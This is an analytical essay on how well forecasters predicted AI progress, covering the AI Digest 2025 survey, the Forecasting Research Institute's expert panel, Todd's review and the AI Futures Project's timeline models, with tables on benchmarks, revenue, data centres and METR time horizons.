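Outdated data made the Cybench forecast worse. Respondents were shown a best score of 35 percent because the organizers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62 percent. The same gain from 45 percent would have given a forecast of 72 percent and halved the error.

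On SWE-bench Verified, respondents forecast higher scores than models achieved. Some pointed out that companies compete on this benchmark and tune their models for it. Others argued that once scores start climbing steeply, they usually keep rising to the maximum achievable score, which these respondents put at about 90 percent because some problems are faulty. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81 percent. The models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems, so a single model could in principle have come close to the forecast.

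Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't quite comparable. Errors of a few points on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well the forecasters did.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Fewer than two in five did, but 81 percent of their ranges across the five benchmarks contained the outcome. The share was 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 70 percent for Cybench. Carlini's readers had done far worse. The 81 percent figure is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because different people's ranges for the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

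### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The organizers also asked for forecasts of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the 80 percent ranges contained the outcome.

Respondents saw figures that added up to $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion base, and the second row of this table corrects only the base.

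| Starting revenue | Growth | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, as shown | 3.4× | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 3.4× | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 4.75× | $30.4 billion |

On this calculation, the old data account for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 40 percent, and the rest comes from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected base gives only $19.2 billion.

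The old data may have mattered less than that. Someone who noticed the August date and expected revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied $4.7 billion by 3.4 for the 16 months to December 2025, which gives $16 billion. Multiplying the corrected base of $6.4 billion by 2.5 gives the same result, so the old base would explain none of this person's error.

Respondents could have made a much better forecast from the figures on the page. These showed OpenAI's revenue growing from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion ten months later, and Anthropic's from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. If each company had kept growing at its own rate, OpenAI would have reached about $18.4 billion by the end of 2025 and Anthropic $6.3 billion, for a total of about $25 billion. This extrapolation was chosen in hindsight, but it uses only data that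 respondents had in front of them. Perhaps they thought such growth could not last. They may also have given too much weight to OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which was on the same page.

Cotra made the same error despite coming third overall. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she predicted about $17 billion. She first blamed a misreading, having thought the question was about revenue for the whole year. Then she realized she had probably just multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate that seemed right, which would have given the same answer under either reading. Epoch AI also doubts that misreading was the main problem. Of the 33 written reasons for revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

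### Risk ratings and public concern

OpenAI rates its models from low to critical in several areas of risk, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise. The median was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three rises as having happened. By that count, the medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time.

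That result depends on a disputed ruling on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the question could not have a clear answer. Without that question, the average score is a respectable 0.14. Respondents who gave it a low probability mostly argued that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

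The last question was about a Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. About 0.4 percent had been naming computers or advancing technology. Respondents expected this to reach 2 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6 percent. A few forecast more than 5 percent because they expected job losses and fears about AI safety to get much more attention.

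### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps the people who use it. The answers are due at the end of December. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how the AI Futures Project's staff did the year before. Three who gave their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That is a good result, though their colleague Eli Lifland was in charge of settling the questions and choosing the scoring method, and kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous for that reason.

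One new question is about the doubling time of METR's 50 percent time horizon. The organizers will take the models that set a record in the last twelve months of measurements and fit a line to the logarithm of their horizons. This uses more of the data than a question about the single highest result, which might be a fluke. The rules allow for a new set of tasks of comparable difficulty and exclude AI systems that cost more to run than a person would cost to hire.

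Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* takes play-money bets on the same question. Early in the year, bettors gave about a 70 percent chance that the doubling time would be below four and a half months, while the figure for METR's whole series is more than six months. The question may be hard to settle because METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached that range.

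Some forecasts for 2026 by Cotra, a successful respondent the year before, can already be compared with results. In January she expected a FrontierMath score of about 80 percent, which AI passed by September. She also predicted revenue of $110 billion across the same three companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion without xAI by July. She had raised her revenue forecast after the previous year's miss, but it still implied growth of only 3.6 times, less than in 2025. By March, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, she had also raised her guess for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100, if anyone could still measure it.

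Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews progress on them as of mid-August. AI had solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game. It had also proved enough new mathematics that she considered one of the five unlikely tasks, writing a publishable research paper, beaten "in spirit". But she was unsure whether an AI agent could organize a child's birthday party, and was confident that none had organized a wedding. She thought AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and practical arrangements roughly on schedule.

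### Todd's comparison of forecasting groups

Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress in 2026. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

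Several of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines his figures with group medians from two of the institute's reports, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Quantity | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What happened |
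|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also thought about benchmark gains in percentage points rather than doublings. If a score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess much too low. A chart with a logarithmic scale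 would have helped only with the second mistake.

Like the Cybench and revenue forecasts, the time horizon forecasts suffered from old data. The institute began its survey on 20 April and listed the current value as 1.5 hours. METR published a much higher result on 8 May, when most of the survey period was over. Forecasters who thought they were predicting a doubling in eight months were predicting roughly the level a model had already reached.

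Todd presents strong evidence that almost everyone was too cautious, but his evidence for ranking the groups is weaker. He compares central forecasts with outcomes rather than scoring full probability distributions. The groups did not all answer the same questions at the same time, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. He also judges company leaders generously, since he says that what they predicted would happen within six months took 6 to 18 months.

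AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Did the right people answer?

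The AI Digest respondents came much closer than Todd on FrontierMath. By January 2025 their median for the end of 2025 was 40 percent. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd describes his forecasts as rushed, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that AI Digest had mainly reached people who already expected very fast progress, and progress in 2025 was very fast. The same people might have been far less accurate in a slow year.

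Selection can't explain everything, however. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions, on average, than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* used the same questions with a much smaller group. Early in 2025, its 15 forecasters expected 65.7 percent on FrontierMath, far above both the AI Digest median and the outcome. Its eight revenue forecasters expected $16.3 billion, almost exactly the AI Digest figure, so the revenue error doesn't seem peculiar to the people AI Digest recruited.

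The AI Futures Project noted that its respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. It wrote that, taken naively, this would suggest such AI is on track for 2030. The two groups were equally accurate, which is a good reason to reject that inference. As in the XPT, people who agree about future scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Erdil, for example, expects human-level AI much later than Lifland does but does not necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks.

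### From benchmark scores to real-world effects

Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to most of the others. Respondents seem to have expected benchmark scores, revenue and public concern to rise together. In 2025, revenue ended at nearly twice its forecast and public concern at less than a third of its forecast. Scores rose about as much as the median respondent predicted, so knowing them in advance would not have corrected either error.

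Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, a benchmark designed to track AI research, leaves out much of the work. Its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate, and recommends collecting more. More data would probably help with forecasting something like public concern. But a lack of data is a less convincing explanation for the revenue forecasts, because respondents had a usable trend and forecast well below it.

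Revenue is also only a loose measure of what AI does for the economy. The three companies' $30.4 billion is equivalent to about 0.1 percent of US output, so it could grow nearly fivefold in a year with no visible effect on GDP. Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026.

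## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members it selected, whereas AI Digest's respondents were self-selected. It plans to survey the panel about once a month until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the aim as replacing bold claims about AI with falsifiable forecasts. The surveys have since covered much of what trend analysts measure, including benchmark scores, data centres and METR's time horizons.

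### Who answers and what they see

The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited AI scientists and prominent economists. It started with 339: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

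Prominent people are not necessarily accurate forecasters, so the expert median is best read as the advice a well-chosen adviser would give a government. The median expert spent only 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls waves, and explained each forecast in about 92 words. Not every panelist answers every survey. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

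Panellists often see a recent value of the quantity they are forecasting, and sometimes that value is wrong. For a question on the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the organizers gave a baseline of 2 percent from a draft study. The study's estimate later changed to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030, which is nine times the original baseline but only 4.4 times the revised midpoint. An expert who multiplied the baseline by nine would have answered 37 percent if given the revised midpoint, while one who reasoned about how offices will work in 2030 might still have answered 18 percent.

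Expert forecasts sometimes depart from the trend. Extrapolation gave 6.8 percent growth in US white-collar employment by 2030, but the median expert expected 2 percent.

### Combining the answers

For most quantities, each panellist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the institute reports the median of a group's 50th percentiles. A few extreme answers have little effect on this median, but it doesn't show how much the panellists disagree. For example, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent and another quarter gave more than 81 percent.

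Murphy and colleagues therefore also built pooled distributions, which combine each expert's own uncertainty with the differences between experts. Across all the questions where panellists could express uncertainty, 49 percent of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between experts. The typical expert's standard deviation was thus about 0.7 times the pool's (the square root of 0.49), so a range based on a single expert would be roughly 30 percent too narrow.

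An expert's field explains very little of this disagreement. The organizers compared the four expert groups in pairs on every question with a clear "more progress" direction and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The public differed more, expecting less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons. Members of the public with good forecasting records in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those with bad records, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower expectations.

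### Data centres, electricity and investment

In Wave 4, in late 2025, panellists forecast the worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centres, meaning sites that can draw at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put this capacity at 36 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. The table gives the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the end of 2030 and the growth they imply.

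| | Capacity in 2030 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92 GW | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Superforecasters | 86 GW | 16% | 4.8 years |
| Public | 83 GW | 15% | 5.0 years |
| IEA projections | 62–108 GW | 9–20% | 3.8–7.7 years |

All three groups' forecasts were near the middle of the IEA's range, but this isn't independent confirmation because anyone could look up the projections. Panellists also gave different written reasons for these similar forecasts. Some called the building boom a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff.

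These growth rates are much lower than Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, but a forecaster could believe both because the two measure different things. Hyperscale sites also run ordinary cloud services, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

An earlier question covered AI's electricity use specifically. The median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1 percent, and 12 percent by 2040. At that pace, AI's share would double roughly every two years until 2030, then every 13 years. The 2030 forecast fits the data-centre forecast reasonably well. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 460 GW, so 7 percent is about 32 GW, or a third of the hyperscale capacity that experts forecast for the whole world.

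The investment question was less useful. The median expert expected annual private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, as measured by a series that Our World in Data publishes. Murphy and colleagues warn that this series probably leaves out spending by listed companies, their internal research, data centres and hardware. These make up most of what a trend analyst would want to count, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would be little help in estimating how much computing AI developers will be able to afford.

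### The time-horizon question

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast METR's longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year. This was the panel's most direct test against a trend line. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

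With 8.4 months left in the year and a doubling time of T months, a trend extrapolation gives

horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/T)

The result depends on which past period the analyst extrapolates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year.

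| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Rate in 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9 hours |
| Rate in 2025 | 4.4 months | 5.6 hours |
| Four-month doubling | 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 7.5 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians match the slowest trend almost exactly, but this doesn't prove that the panellists used that trend. Some may have guessed that the record would roughly double. A median can also fall between the forecasts of people who expected a slowdown and those of people who extended the recent rate.

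There was a reasonable case for the slow trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. But recent evidence was against the slow trend. Cotra's January forecast was equivalent to a doubling every five months, and she had abandoned it as too conservative weeks before the panel forecast slower growth.

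The formula starts the trend at 1.5 hours on 20 April, whereas trend analysts date a horizon from the model's release. If the record model had come out two months earlier, the seven-month trend would give 4.2 hours and the four-month trend 9.1, and the panel's medians would be below both. Testing delays lower the projected record, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. The record on 31 December will therefore probably belong to a model from the autumn or earlier.

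The higher result METR published on 8 May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from there, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours at the end of the year and the four-month trend gives 12. For the experts' and superforecasters' medians to be right, the record could rise by no more than 10 to 13 percent in almost eight months.

METR had added no newer measurement to its time-horizon page by August, but the median forecasts had probably already proved wrong. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally outperformed an early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not use those tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability, but judged it roughly on trend.

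How METR handles its data could affect the answer more than the choice between the experts' forecast and the superforecasters'. If the gap between Mythos Preview's horizons at 50 and 80 percent success is typical, its 50 percent horizon would be 12 to 19 hours, around the 16-hour mark where METR's estimates become unreliable. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so 3.1 hours would become 4.0 to 4.6. The baseline would rise too, and the doubling time would hardly change, so a question about the growth rate would have been safer.

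### Eight-hour tasks

Panellists also forecast when AI would reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Their answers don't fit well with their forecasts for 2026. The last column shows how slowly the horizon would have to double for both forecasts to hold, measured from the end of 2026 to the middle of each group's median year.

| | End of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
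|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 89 months |

So the experts' median forecasts followed the long-run trend for eight months, then implied that growth would suddenly become about five times slower in January 2027. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in February 2027.

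Some of the gap may reflect doubts about measurement rather than about AI. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or longer, so a forecaster might reasonably have worried that METR would be unable to confirm the result. The median forecaster may also differ between the two questions. Neither reason seems enough to explain a delay of three years, let alone ten. Extending a trend by a few months takes one multiplication, but extending it to 2030 requires accepting a number that may feel absurd, and many people seem to have rejected the number for that reason.

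The superforecasters' predicted date here was two years earlier than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament they had given AI's benchmark gains lower probabilities than the experts had. Perhaps they had learned from underestimating those gains. The mix of experts is a less likely explanation. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers, but in the first three waves their forecasts were much the same as the computer scientists'.

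The reversal holds for only some questions. In Wave 4, the superforecasters expected slightly less data-centre capacity than the experts did. They also gave a later date than the experts (2033, against 2032) for the first three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each.

Both groups also expect a long gap between eight-hour software tasks and artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defined as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Unlike most professional work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. For its November 2026 update, METR added more open-ended work, including designing new AI evaluations. Its staff judged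 none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This gives some support for expecting a gap, but not for one of 19 or 20 years.

### What changed between Waves 1 and 8

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their minds, which a new sample each year could not. In Wave 1 and Wave 8, about nine months apart, panellists forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

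Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome changed from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" by Wave 8.

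Individual forecasts changed a good deal in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 15 percent raised their forecast and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. Experts mostly moved toward the middle of the scale. The chance they gave level 8 or higher rose from 63 percent in the first wave to 70 percent in Wave 8, but the chance they gave level 9 or higher rose only from 32 to 35 percent. After nine months in which AI repeatedly beat their benchmark forecasts, more experts were persuaded that AI resembles electricity, but few were persuaded that it resembles agriculture.

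### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most quoted early result was partly a mistake. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a helpful assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

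The panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They had not given those probabilities. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections to treating the forecasts as probabilities. The first was that a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true in full. The second, more serious objection was that an expected share of the vote is not a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

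If p is the probability of rapid progress, then

expected share = p × (share choosing "rapid" if it happens) + (1 − p) × (share choosing it if it doesn't)

The expected share equals p only if every panelist would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and none would choose it otherwise. If 80 percent would choose it in a rapid world and 15 percent would choose it otherwise, an expected share of 23 percent means that p is 12 percent. If 60 percent would choose it in a rapid world and nobody would otherwise, the same expected share means that p is 38 percent.

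The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who had discussed the problem with the institute, published a full explanation. The correction was quick and proper, but it left LEAP without a direct estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

Later answers allow a rough check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on Wave 9, gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 as 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall figure at 0.3 percent. Assuming that moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, these numbers are consistent only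 if the chance of rapid progress is 24 percent or less. For 2050, the figures are 1 percent if progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid and 2 percent overall, which gives a limit of 25 percent. Medians don't combine as neatly as averages, so these limits are approximate, but they suggest that the original 23 percent was not far too low.

The institute's summary of Wave 8 contains a smaller error of the same kind. A heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, but that median assumes that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The experts thought such agreement 80 percent likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in the later 2050s.

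### Were superforecasters "bullish" about AI forecasting?

The other public dispute was about emphasis. In Wave 5, panellists forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group.

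Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, citing the reasons the superforecasters had written. The superforecaster score that AI systems must beat dates from 2024, and the systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one superforecaster noted that, with enough attempts, one of them would eventually beat the score by luck.

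The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters and the blog post did mention that people disagreed about the milestone's significance. A forecaster who expects AI to pass a test soon may think the test is easy, not that AI is impressive. Superforecasters are used to reading resolution rules closely, which may also help explain why they gave earlier dates than the experts for both ForecastBench and METR's eight-hour tasks.

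AI systems came close to the milestone earlier than any group's median forecast. When Good Judgment wrote, superforecasters scored 0.40 on questions taken from prediction markets and the nearest AI system scored 0.59, where lower is better. The institute announced a tie in July 2026, with one AI system ranking above the superforecasters on market questions.

Dominus (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes what the market scores show. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, and of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. The superforecasters' median and the AI system Cassi came closest. A tie between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both stayed near an accurate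 price they had been given.

### Accuracy so far

Most LEAP questions are about 2030 or later, so there are few final results. Several forecasts are already too low.

| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% about when the survey closed in December 2025 |
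| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | Solved in 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Only 23 percent of experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more on FrontierMath by 2030. The question covered the benchmark's first three tiers, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98 percent on the harder fourth tier. On the Millennium Prize question, a forecast of 60 percent earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but this overstates the panel's accuracy because the forecast covered fifteen years, and the experts would surely have given a far lower probability for the first year alone.

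The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. Each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the survey opened, four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 14 percent, or about two problems, so it was already too low by three. The forecast was clearly wrong, but chance variation in one model's score on such a small test can account for much of the error.

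Each row of the table concerns a record or a first, and a forecast of this kind can be proved too low years before its deadline, but not too high. If half of the panel's forecasts for 2030 were too high and half too low, only the low ones would be visible as errors in 2026. The table therefore doesn't show that LEAP's experts are always too cautious.

Some early results will also depend on how the questions are worded. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

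The questions about the end of 2026 will be the first large group on which forecasts can prove either too high or too low. They include data-centre capacity and the value of AI companies per employee. For value per employee, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of $13 million or less and a 25 percent chance of $21 million or more. Ranges like this one will be the first real test of the experts' calibration.

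## The AI Futures Project's timeline models

While LEAP's experts give quick answers to many questions, a small group at the AI Futures Project has spent more than two years on the single question of when AI will take over the work of developing AI, and has built its own models to answer it.

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which a company automates all its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. A supplement contains the forecast behind those dates, with models built by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic and separate estimates from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Lifland held first place in a RAND forecasting programme, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. Jurkovic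 was a part-time intern at METR.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, asked when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the AI for every research engineer it has, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The AI has to write and run experiments but doesn't have to decide which ones are worth running.

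### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first of their two methods extrapolates METR's 80 percent time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The ranges in the table are 80 percent intervals. Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, from measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months |
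| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgment |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| Chance that doublings get faster | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 40% | Judgment, with some support from recent data |
| Size of the acceleration | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Judgment |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgment, from price trends |
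| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgment |

Only the starting horizon is a direct measurement. The two forecasters' median estimates of the horizon needed differ by a factor of about 80. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects at a real company would be enough. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the world's best engineers. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform them long before it reached a horizon of years.

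They gave two reasons why doublings might get faster. First, METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. Second, a person who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be harder. They admitted that the first reason relied on few data points and that the second might not apply to AI.

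A simplified calculation shows how much the acceleration matters. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes in March 2025 and the target is 256 hours, close to Jurkovic's median. The horizon must grow by a factor of 1,024, which is ten doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches the target 45 months later, in December 2028.

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total for n doublings is

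4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

With n = 10, this is 45 × (1 − 0.349), or 29.3 months. AI then reaches the target in August 2027, 16 months earlier than it would without acceleration. Adding four months for speed and cost and subtracting 1.2 months for the companies' private lead gives November 2027 with acceleration and early 2029 without it.

The full simulation drew random values for the inputs thousands of times. It also assumed that AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, which made the predicted dates earlier.

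### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts with RE-Bench, the machine learning research benchmark that the AI Digest survey also used. He and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly what the best human would get with eight hours per problem. The record was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 2 to past records, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

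An AI with that score would still lack much of what a superhuman coder needs. The forecasters listed the missing abilities and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives their medians.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
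| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
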